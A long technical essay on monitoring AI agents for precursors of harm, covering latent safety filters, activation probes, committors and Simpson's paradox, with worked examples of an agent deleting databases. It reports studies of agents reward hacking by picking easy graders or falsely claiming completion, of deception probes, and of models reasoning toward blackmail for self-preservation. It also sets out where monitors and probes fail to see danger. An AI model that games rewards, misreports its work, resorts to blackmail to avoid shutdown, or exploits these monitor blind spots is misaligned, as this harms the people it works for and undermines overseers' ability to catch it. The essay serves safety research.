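Let c = 0, a = −1 and u = 0, and consider two runs that start with x₁ = 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, nothing changes and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1 × eᵗ, so h is 1 − 0.05 × eᵗ. In that run, h falls below zero after about 3 units of time and reaches −6.4 after 5. The latent is 0 throughout both runs, and the latent model, dz/dt = u, predicts it exactly, so a monitor that compares predicted latents with actual ones will find no error. No monitor that receives only latents and control inputs can tell the two runs apart, however many past values it stores.

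Whether discarding x₂ is dangerous depends on how it behaves:

- If x₂ shrinks by itself (a is positive) and x₁ is bounded, x₂ stays within a limited range, and a designer can allow for it with a safety margin.
- If x₂ affects the latent (c is not zero), a monitor can calculate it as (dz/dt − u) / c. This also divides the measurement noise by c, so with c = 0.01 the noise becomes 100 times larger.
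- If x₂ grows and never affects the latent, no score based on the latent can guarantee safety, unless there is a limit to how much x₂ can reduce h.

Control theorists call a system detectable if every part of the state that the observations don't reveal decays on its own. Mootz and colleagues require this only of the parts that safety depends on. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, they prove that a finite margin is enough if this weaker condition holds and that no certificate exists if it fails. An engineer with a linear model of the system can therefore check the condition before training a filter.

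### The fibre defect

To calculate the margin, choose a reference state x_z in each fibre. The fibre defect is the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at that state:

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x), over the reachable states x with E(x) = z

Let φ(z) be the filter's safety score, and suppose it never exceeds the true safety of the reference state. Then h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) for every reachable state.

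In the paper's example, b = 1, c = 0, there is no control input, x₁ is fixed at 0.5, and x₂ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent score is 1 − z, and the reference state has x₂ = 0.

| a, the rate at which x₂ shrinks | Latent score | Fibre defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | Infinite | None |

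The score is the same in every row. In the third row, x₂ settles at 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so true safety approaches 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 while the filter still outputs 0.5.

A real latent model also makes prediction errors, which require a second margin. Let γ be the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent, L the steepest rate at which the score changes with the latent, and α the rate that limits how fast the filter lets the score fall. Mootz and colleagues prove that true safety stays above

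−(L × γ / α + the largest fibre defect)

if the run starts with a score of at least −L × γ / α. This "transfer bound" is negative, so the designer has to build the margin into the filter, and then check that the filter can still enforce the stricter limit.

Prediction error and the fibre defect can give opposite impressions of an encoder. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders for a simulated cart balancing a pole. In each pair, one encoder had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent. These encoders had a somewhat *larger* prediction error on average, 1.29 compared with 0.96, but the median estimate of the fibre defect fell from 0.803 to 0.032. The estimated margins left the filter some room to operate with 29 of these 30 encoders and with none of the 29 others tested. (One of the others had let the cart leave the track.)

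The experiment is easier than a real application because the encoders received the true physical state instead of images. The cart also stayed on the track with all 59 tested encoders, so the encoders differed in the guarantees the bound could give but not in outcome.

### When prediction error does give a warning

Many failures show up in the world model's predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose world model had no training data on entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The researchers train several networks to predict the next latent and treat strong disagreement between them as a hazard in its own right.

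Disagreement among the networks is not always a reliable signal, because they may all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks still largely agreed there, and a filter that relied on disagreement let the car crash.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one encoded from the next image. The filter uses the lowest safety score within a range of latents around its prediction, and the range grows if errors exceed it too often. This adaptive form of conformal calibration does not need exchangeable data. With a target of 10% and an adjustment step of 0.05, at most 11.9% of errors fall outside an uncapped range over 1,000 steps. With this method, the car turned away from the obstacle in time. However, the guarantee concerns errors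 in the latent. Those errors are zero in the two-coordinate system, so the range would never widen there.

### Counting what a latent mixes

Calculating the fibre defect requires the true state and a formula for safety, which engineers working with images rarely have. In their November study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues instead calculate an overlap from logged transitions, each consisting of a latent, an action and a label, "safe" or "hazard". Exact latents almost never repeat, so they group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains one labelled "hazard".

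The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard. The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, and so it refuses all the safe transitions there:

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with a hazard) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

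A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this figure exactly, so no lower figure is possible.

In the delete command example, if the description includes only the screen, all 910 harmless runs share a cell with the 90 harmful ones, so the overlap is 100%. If the description also includes the server, only the ten harmless production runs share a cell with harmful ones, so the overlap is 10/910, or 1.1%.

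If one of the 900 test runs had ended in harm, the overlap would return to 100%, although the risk on a test server would be only about 0.1%. The overlap also tends to fall as the cells become smaller, and it would be zero if every transition had its own cell. The overlap is therefore most useful for comparing latents divided into the same number of cells.

### A block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and one block sits somewhere in the maze. The encoders receive the ball's position and speed along with two camera images, and only the images show the block. An action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during five pushes or while braking afterwards.

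The "planner latent" comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The "jointly trained latent" comes from the same kind of model, also trained to predict the safety labels. The "safety latent" comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the safety labels. The researchers trained a classifier on each latent and calibrated its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
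|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as they were calibrated to do, but that figure averages over every kind of hazard. The filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that only the block caused. Most hazards involved the walls, and the ball's position and speed are enough to predict many of those. The overall miss rate therefore doesn't show that the filter was nearly useless for avoiding the block.

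Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The safety latent reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other filters reduced wall contacts to at most 1%, but largely by stopping the ball.

To test whether each latent encoded any information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, and differ only in the block's position, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent separated none of the pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent separated 10% of the pairs, and the filter on the safety latent separated 86%.

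The world model that produced the planner latent had reconstructed actions from latents, which is Toso and colleagues' remedy. This may not have helped because the robot's pushes cannot move the block.

### Absent from the latent, or missed by the probe

A latent can contain information about a hazard even when a classifier fails to find it. Suppose a latent contains two numbers, one for which of two servers is live and one for which server the agent is about to wipe. Harm follows when they match. If all four combinations are equally common, the linear probe with the most accurate predicted probabilities assigns each combination a 50% chance of harm. The mutual information between the latent and harm, as estimated from this probe, is zero, even though a probe that could compare the two numbers would predict harm perfectly.

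Kim and colleagues' measure therefore gives only a lower bound on the information in an observation. A better probe might raise the colour camera's value of 0.221, although colour images plausibly show little about heat until the wax melts.

Scene pairs provide stronger evidence because they test the latent directly. In the planner latent, the median distance between the two scenes of a pair was 0.0012% of the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. A probe would have to magnify that difference about 80,000 times to match an ordinary difference between scenes, and would magnify any noise with it, so for practical purposes this latent contains no information about the block. In the jointly trained latent, the figure was 1.1%, so a better probe might separate more than 10% of the pairs. In the safety latent, it was 88%.

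The safety encoder received the same images as the other two and could distinguish most pairs, so the images showed the block and the other encoders discarded that information. A second encoder was therefore enough here, whereas the opaque bottle requires a touch sensor or some other new source of evidence.

### Signals before a robot fails

Researchers can also train a probe on the activations of the network that controls an agent (the numbers the network computes while processing its input). Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, did this for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which reduced the robot's success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognize the steps shortly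 before a failure.

In the failed runs, the best probe distinguished these steps from others with an AUROC of 0.972. The variation in the robot's actions when the image changed slightly gave an AUROC of 0.496, about chance. The probe scored only 0.689 when the researchers shifted the image sideways instead of covering part of it, so at least some of what it had learned was specific to the covered images or to the runs they came from.

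A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because most steps do not precede a failure. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 steps do, and that the probe flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 18 steps correctly and 49 wrongly, so only 27% of its warnings are right.

Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with unaltered images. In those runs, the best probe still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. But if one warning was correct for each failure, an average of almost 2.9 warnings per episode would remain unexplained.

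The paper acknowledges other limits. The probe was trained and tested on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the study does not show that it can predict failures in new episodes. An automatic rule marked the moment of each failure, and the robot may have been beyond recovery well before then.

### Signals before a language model acts

Several groups have looked for similar signals in language models. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained linear probes on part of a model's written reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be aligned with safety goals. Earlier predictions were less reliable. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 when the probe had all of it.

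Other studies use an agent's internal states to predict its behavior. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) aligns runs at the step where an agent decides whether to deceive, and uses only internal states from before that step to detect the coming deception. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last input token, before the model begins its reply, to predict whether the model will propose a harmful tool call.

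Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, report detailed figures for predicting an agent's next action. They added loopholes to a text-based game of household tasks, so an agent could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished. They also fine-tuned models on varying amounts of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). From each model's activations, they computed a score for how much its internal state resembled reward hacking.

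For a model called Qwen, this score had an AUROC of 0.769 for predicting whether the next action would exploit a loophole. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of the exploits, but only about 2.5% of steps came before an exploit. In 1,000 steps, a monitor would raise 200 alarms, of which 17 would catch one of the 25 exploits and 183 would be false.

The activation score was much weaker at predicting bad actions in general, with an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next words and facts about its situation raised this to 0.667. The version of Qwen with the highest average activation score was not the one that exploited loopholes most often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score reflects a tendency, which leads to harm only if the agent has an opportunity to act on it.

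The timing of a probe's response matters as much as how well the probe separates good runs from bad ones. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a less serious failure, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its output limit. Checking only whether the output had reached the limit gave a nearly perfect AUROC, but by then it was too late to warn anyone. The researchers therefore set each probe's threshold so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of normal responses in a separate dataset, and measured when the alarms came. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began in two models, but after it began in the third.

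By this standard, some successful probes detect harm without predicting it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports on probes that check an agent after each tool call for signs that it is pursuing a hidden task. An alarm raised after a call that deletes a database would come too late to prevent that deletion, but it might prevent later ones.

Probes also depend on what the agent represents. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that deception probes rely on a conflict between what a model says and the goal it represents internally. A model that sincerely regards a harmful action as right might have no such conflict to detect.

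Honest mistakes present the same problem. If an agent on a production server has read exactly the same text as one on a test server, the two agents' activations will also be the same, apart from random variation, so a probe of those activations cannot distinguish the agent that is about to delete customers' data from the one that isn't.

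## How a description creates apparent precursors

Monitors can also make the opposite mistake and treat something harmless as a precursor. An apparent precursor is a state or feature that looks like a precursor only because of how someone grouped or sampled the situations. Acting on one can waste effort or even lead an operator to remove a safeguard.

### A request that does no harm

Suppose the agent at the delete screen sometimes asks for elevated permission on the server. It asks in 80% of production runs and 10% of test runs. The request does not affect the outcome. Whether or not the agent asks, 90% of production runs and none of the test runs end in harm.

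The arithmetic for this agent is the same as for the login banner. The table also shows what happens if a software update makes the agent ask in every test run, or if the operator forbids requests.

| | Runs | Runs that end in harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, request | 170 | 72 | 42% |
| Original agent, no request | 830 | 18 | 2% |
| Updated agent, request | 980 | 72 | 7% |
| Updated agent, no request | 20 | 18 | 90% |
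| Requests forbidden | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

The request is a proxy, a feature associated with harm only because something else (here, the server) affects both. It meets the raised-risk criterion, since 42% is well above the average of 9%, but not the causal criterion.

An operator who overlooked this might forbid requests. The original figures show harm in only 2% of runs without a request, so the operator would expect about 22 harmful runs in every 1,000. In fact, 90 runs would still be harmful, and the monitor could no longer use requests as a sign of harm. Training the agent to make fewer requests would fail for the same reason.

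### When a proxy is good enough

A monitor only has to predict harm, and a proxy can do that as long as the setting stays the same. In that case, if the monitor cannot see the server, it doesn't matter why the request predicts harm. With the same losses as before (2 units for each alarm and 10 for each deleted database), raising an alarm at every request reduces the total loss from 900 to 520, as it did with the banner.

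After the update, a monitor that still relied on the old figures would raise 980 alarms, 908 of them false, for a total loss of 2,140, more than twice the loss with no monitor. With re-estimated risks, the monitor would instead treat the *absence* of a request as the precursor, and the loss would be 760.

The risk on each type of server is the same after the update, so a monitor that could observe the server type would need no adjustment. A cause can also stop predicting harm, for instance if a new permission setting blocked all deletions on production servers. But a proxy is more fragile, because it fails if the cause stops leading to harm or if the proxy stops accompanying the cause.

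Sentences in a language model's written reasoning can look like precursors without having much effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models' reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like motives.

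The researchers took pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail, 20 from each of four models. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue 100 times from that point. Models often restate a removed idea later, so they also looked specifically at continuations in which the idea never returned.

Removing a self-preservation statement in this way hardly changed the mix of outcomes. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

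This is evidence about the sentences rather than the motive, because the prompt stayed the same throughout and a wish to survive could have influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning. The experiment also does not show how well such statements predict blackmail, because all the original reasoning led to it.

### Backups that appear to cause harm

Grouping can also make a safeguard look like a precursor. Suppose the agent sometimes makes a backup before it runs the delete command, and that test servers occasionally hold data that matters. A backup reduces the risk from 90% to 50% on production servers and from 2% to 1% on test servers. The agent makes one in 80% of production runs but only 10% of test runs. In 10,000 runs, we would expect:

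| | Runs with a backup | Of these, harmful | Runs without a backup | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Test | 900 | 9 (1%) | 8,100 | 162 (2%) |
| All | 1,700 | 409 (24%) | 8,300 | 342 (4%) |

Backups reduce the risk on both types of server, yet harm is six times as common in runs with a backup because 47% of those runs are on production servers, compared with 2% of runs without one. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

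To estimate the effect of backups, we have to apply each policy to the same mix of servers. If the agent made a backup in every run, 590 runs would end in harm (1,000 × 50% + 9,000 × 1%). If it never made one, 1,080 would (1,000 × 90% + 9,000 × 2%). At present 751 do, so an operator who trusted the pooled percentages and banned backups would cause 329 more harmful runs.

This calculation assumes that, on each type of server, the runs with backups were otherwise no more dangerous than the runs without them. If the agent mainly backed up the largest databases, and those were the most likely to be harmed, we would also need to separate the runs by database size.

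Separating runs by every available variable would be a mistake, however. Suppose the log records whether the data could be recovered afterwards, and harm occurs exactly when it could not. Then no run with recoverable data ends in harm and every other run does, with or without a backup. Backups would appear useless because they prevent harm by making data recoverable, and we would be comparing only runs with the same recoverability. We should separate runs by variables that influence both the backup and the harm, such as the server, and not by the backup's own effects.

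### Turning points and the committor

A cell with an average risk of 50% is a turning point, where a run could still go either way, if every state in it has a risk near 50%. If half the states have a risk near 0% and the other half near 100%, the cell still looks like a turning point, but earlier events have already largely settled the outcome.

Chemists have a test for this, which they use when simulating rare changes such as freezing, in which a small crystal forms in a liquid and then either grows or dissolves. The test uses the committor of a state, which is the probability that a system starting from that state will reach one outcome before the other. According to *Pathways to self-organization* (2016), Lars Onsager first used the idea, under the name "splitting probability", to analyse how ions separate. To estimate the committor, chemists start many simulations from the same arrangement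 of atoms, each with new random momenta, and count how many end in each outcome.

For an agent, we can define the committor as the probability that a run reaches harm before a safe end, given the current state and the agent's policy. Unlike riskₖ, it has no fixed horizon. It is 1 in a bad state and 0 at a safe end. In any other state, it is the average of the committors of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

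For example, suppose an agent is working on a production server. At each step it deletes the database with probability 0.2, hands the job to a human with probability 0.2, and otherwise keeps reading the documentation. If a handover counts as a safe end, the committor c while the agent is reading satisfies

c = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × c

so c is 0.5. This is a real turning point, because the agent's later choices determine what happens. Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights*, solved equations of this kind for a model of a genetic switch with several million states.

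McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, dispute the view that the committor is the perfect measure of progress, because it depends on where someone draws the boundaries of the two outcomes. For instance, a protein's "folded" state has several defensible definitions, and each gives a slightly different committor. They expect the choice of boundaries to matter little when the system tends to stay in either end state for a long time.

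A handover may not be such a state. If the human then deletes the database half the time, and we follow the run until the job is over, the equation becomes c = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × c. The committor is then 0.75, although the agent behaves as before.

### The histogram test

To test whether a cell is a real turning point, we can save many states from it, run each many times, and draw a histogram of the estimated committors. Suppose we save 100 states and run each 20 times. The table gives the expected number of states in each row, rounded, for three cells with the same average committor.

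| Re-runs that end in harm, out of 20 | Every state has a committor of 50% | Half have 0% and half have 100% | Committors range evenly from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 1–5 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| 6–14 | 96 | 0 | 43 |
| 15–19 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 5 |

A cell consists of turning points only if every state in it has a committor of 0.5. An average committor of 0.5 is not enough to show this, because, as *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) points out, committors distributed evenly between 0 and 1 have the same average.

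The number of re-runs also matters. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) notes that the histogram combines the real variation between states with random variation from the limited number of runs. If the true committors have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we run each state N times, the variance of the estimates is

σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²) / N

With N = 1, this is μ(1 − μ) whatever the value of σ, so one run per state can't show whether the cell is mixed. Two runs per state help because their outcomes differ half the time if the state's committor is 50%, but never if it is 0% or 100%. When every committor is 50%, random variation alone gives a standard deviation of 0.11 with 20 runs per state and 0.05 with 100.

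### Crystals in a nickel alloy

Crystal size, though an obvious measure, proved a misleading guide to whether a crystal would keep growing in an alloy of nickel and aluminium. Liang, Díaz Leines and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al*, simulated 6,912 atoms of the molten alloy at 20% below its melting temperature. The average committor, here the probability of solidifying, rose steadily with the size of the largest crystal and reached 0.5 at 427 atoms.

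They then took 100 arrangements in which the largest crystal had exactly 427 atoms, and ran 100 simulations from each. The committors covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so "a crystal of 427 atoms" described a mixed cell and did not identify a turning point.

Adding a measure of how regular the crystal was did not solve the problem. Among 214 arrangements with small, highly regular crystals of about 320 atoms, the committors still covered the whole range. The missing variable was chemical order, which measures how closely the pattern of nickel and aluminium atoms matches that of the most stable crystal. The committors peaked near 1 in 55 arrangements with high chemical order and near 0 in 54 with low chemical order.

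Among small, regular crystals that are otherwise similar, chemical order therefore predicts which will usually grow and which will usually dissolve. Liang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for larger, less regular crystals, so the three variables do not fully describe every route to solidification.

A small error in a description can have the same effect as a missing variable. In *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting*, Church, Blumer and colleagues (2024) simulated a particle crossing a barrier between two valleys. When they described its progress by its position along the line between the valleys, the histogram had a single peak at 0.5. When they rotated that line by three degrees, the histogram peaked near 0 and 1.

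Some descriptions pass the test. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026) tested a coordinate for the formation of salt crystals at three concentrations. For each concentration, the researchers chose 100 arrangements with predicted committors between 0.45 and 0.55 and ran each 20 times. The committors estimated from these runs peaked near 0.5 at all three concentrations.

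Averaging the features of states can create another kind of false turning point that hardly any run passes through. Strand and colleagues studied a particle that can move between two valleys either directly or through a shallow basin to one side. Partway through the crossing, its sideways position falls into two groups, and the average lies between them. Similarly, an average of the logs that precede harm might not resemble any actual log.

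### What to keep fixed in a re-run

The result of a histogram test depends on what the re-runs hold fixed. Chemists keep the positions of the atoms and draw new momenta. In a fully deterministic simulation, if they also kept the momenta, every re-run would repeat the original outcome. Each committor would be 0 or 1, and no coarse description could pass the test.

With a software agent, the more likely error is to hold too little fixed. Suppose half the saved states are on production servers, where the agent's next command is certain to cause harm, and the rest are on test servers, where it is harmless. If an engineer copies only the agent's log and assigns each re-run to a server at random, every state will appear to have a committor of 50%, and the mixed cell will look like a real turning point. To avoid this, the engineer has to copy the server as well and let only the later random events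 vary.

Macar and colleagues did not have this problem, because their scenario existed only as text. Apart from random sampling, only the prompt and the reasoning so far could affect what the model wrote next.

A state with a committor of 1 is not necessarily a point of no return, because the committor assumes the agent keeps its current policy. The histogram shows where chance or the agent's later choices still affect the outcome, which matters for explaining the harm or changing the agent's behaviour.

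### Estimates for learned agents

Researchers already train agents to estimate committors, though usually under another name. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot that plans by scoring possible future situations. Each score estimates the probability of reaching the goal before failing, and the robot learns to estimate this from both successful and failed attempts.

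*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) defines a similar quantity for language-model agents, the probability that an agent will complete its task given its history so far. This probability is an average over all the world states that fit the history. A score of 50% may mean that the outcome is still open, or that it is already settled but the history does not show which way. Re-running the agent from saved world states can distinguish these cases, but a more accurate estimate from the same history cannot.

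*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds a Markov chain from records of agent runs. Its software turns each step into a list of features, such as the type of tool and any error code, and groups similar steps into states. It then counts the moves between states and calculates the probability of reaching success before failure.

The software also checks the grouping by testing whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the present state is known, and whether the chain predicts how long runs take to succeed. In a test on seven sets of simulated runs, a chain fitted to half the runs predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within any given number of steps, with an error of at most 5.3 percentage points.

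A mixed cell such as the delete screen can pass both checks if nothing earlier in the runs distinguishes the servers. The checks test whether the chain describes the runs as a group, which is enough for predicting an overall success rate but not for deciding which runs to stop.

The moment when an agent first favours an action can be another false turning point. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured the probability of each possible action at successive points in the agents' reasoning. The preferred action changed six times on average before an agent committed to one, so an observer who treated the first preference as the decision would often be wrong.

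### Two hundred irrelevant features

A description that is too fine can also create apparent precursors. Suppose an engineer records 200 features of each run, none of them connected with harm, and tests each one for a relationship with harm at the 5% significance level. Each feature has a 5% chance of appearing related to harm, so we expect about ten to appear related. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

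Very small cells cause the same problem. Suppose the engineer divides 1,000 runs into 200 cells of five runs each, and every run has a 9% risk. About 13 cells will contain two or more harmful runs, which makes their apparent risk at least 40%, and about one of those will contain three or more. In the next batch of runs, these cells will be no riskier than the others.

One remedy is for the engineer to divide the 5% level by the number of tests, so that each feature has to pass at the 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%, but makes the engineer more likely to miss features with a real, weak connection.

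The engineer can also repeat the test on runs that were set aside. Each of the ten irrelevant features that passed the first time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing again, so we would expect 0.5 false discoveries. Requiring the effect to have the same direction both times halves this to 0.25. The engineer should set aside whole runs rather than individual steps, because steps from one run resemble one another. If the engineer keeps trying new features until some pass on the second set, that set no longer provides an independent check.

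McGibbon and colleagues' method limits the search itself, building its coordinate from only a few of the many measurements it considers to filter out statistical noise. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes its estimates for rare states less extreme by adding one imaginary visit to every possible next step. With ten states and two outcomes, a state that led directly to failure on all five of its visits gets a failure probability of 6/17 (35%) instead of 100%. A state that never did so in five visits gets 1/17 (6%) instead of zero.

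Searching through many variables is acceptable in itself. Liang and colleagues examined 20 further variables before they settled on chemical order. We would expect one of 20 irrelevant variables to look significant at the 5% level, but chance is a poor explanation for a variable that separates committors near 0 from committors near 1 in more than 100 arrangements.

### Telling the cases apart

The four kinds of apparent precursor respond differently to four tests. In the table, the screen with an average risk of 50% is the mixed cell in which half the servers are production servers and the agent's command always causes harm on those servers.

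| Apparent precursor | Compare runs on the same type of server | Intervene | Re-run saved states | Check against runs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | No difference in risk | Forbidding it prevents no harm | Same risk with or without it | Still 42% against 2% |
| Backup | Lower risk with a backup | Requiring it reduces harm | Lower risk with a backup | Still 24% against 4% |
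| Screen with an average risk of 50% | 0% on one type, 100% on the other | Swapping the server changes the outcome | Peaks at 0 and 1 | Still 50% |
| Irrelevant features | May still differ by chance | Changing them has no effect | Same risk with or without them | About 19 in 20 disappear |

Held-out data from the same source can expose chance findings, but they contain the same proxies, reversals and mixed cells as the original data. An engineer who tests only on held-out data will see the permission request pass every time.

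Interventions can mislead if they put the agent in situations it would never reach by itself. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of adding a thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern, to a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences the model had generated at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An investigator who tried only handwritten sentences might conclude that doubts make no difference. An investigator who used generated sentences could overestimate the effect of doubts, because those sentences may contain more than the intended thought, such as an alternative plan.

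They also used an intervention to test whether reasoning helps to transmit an influence or only accompanies it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, supplied the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they supplied more sentences, which would not have happened if the reasoning had been only a proxy for the hint.

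An engineer can compare runs on the same type of server only if someone knows that the server matters. If nobody knows, a histogram with two peaks can help, because the engineer can compare the states in one peak with those in the other. If the engineer compares 200 features, about ten irrelevant ones will again seem to differ, so the engineer needs to repeat the comparison on a second set of states. The type of server would stand out in both sets, because it would separate the peaks completely.

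Re-running states can take a lot of computation. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009), in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*, say that the large number of trial runs accounts for much of the computation, and Liang and colleagues needed 10,000 simulations for the histogram of 427-atom crystals alone. Software agents also need a safe place to run, because an engineer can't let an agent delete a live database 20 times. The engineer needs a working copy of the server, and if the agent behaves differently there, the histogram will describe its behaviour on the copy rather than on the live server.

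## Hand-chosen features in monitors of language-model agents

A monitor has to estimate risk from what has happened so far, because it cannot re-run each state 20 times before deciding whether to raise an alarm. For a language-model agent, the available record is usually a log of messages and tool calls. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical log, in which each entry records one operation, such as a tool call or a message between agents. The entry for a tool call holds the tool's name and, optionally, a short preview of the arguments and a hash of them. Comparing hashes shows whether two sets of arguments were identical, but not what they were.

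Logging alone can therefore hide a precursor. If the preview ends before the server's address, a delete command looks the same in the preview for both servers, and the hash shows only that the two commands differ.

Nearly every log is unique, so a monitor needs a description of the log with far fewer possible values. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds this description from yes/no questions that experts choose, while *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses categories that a program learns from the outcomes of past runs.

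### Yes/no questions as a state

ProbGuard describes each situation by the answers to n yes/no questions, called predicates:

φ(s) = (φ₁(s), φ₂(s), …, φₙ(s)), where each φᵢ(s) is 1 for yes and 0 for no

With n predicates, there are at most 2ⁿ cells. For the unattended stove, Wang and colleagues use three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away for at least the permitted time.

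The monitor then works as follows:

1. Record some runs and convert each step into its list of answers.
2. Count the moves between states to fit a Markov chain. In the stove example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off went on to turn it on in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%.
3. Calculate, for each state, the probability that a run will never enter an unsafe state. This is one minus the committor of the coarse chain.
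4. While the agent runs, look up its present state and raise an alarm if this probability is below a threshold, θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

For household tasks, ProbGuard also counts one imaginary move to each next state, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does, but only if the designers consider that move possible. A rare dangerous move still gets a small probability even if it doesn't appear in a short record.

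Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced predicate abstraction in 1997 to check programs. Their simplified program keeps every move possible from any state in a cell, so if it can never fail, neither can the original. ProbGuard instead keeps the average frequency of each move, which lets it estimate probabilities but not guarantee that the original system can never fail.

### Warning times and false alarms

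Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. For each driving scenario, they fitted a chain to only 30 runs, then measured how long before a violation the alarm sounded. The table shows the average warning time in seconds for four of the seven scenarios.

| | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
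| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Avoid a collision (left turn) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Avoid a collision (another scenario) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

In the left turn, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.7 lengthened the warning from a third of a second to almost 24 seconds. But at 0.7 the alarm also sounded in every safe run, so it could not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Warning length alone therefore doesn't show that an alarm is useful, since one that sounded at the start of every run would give the longest warnings.

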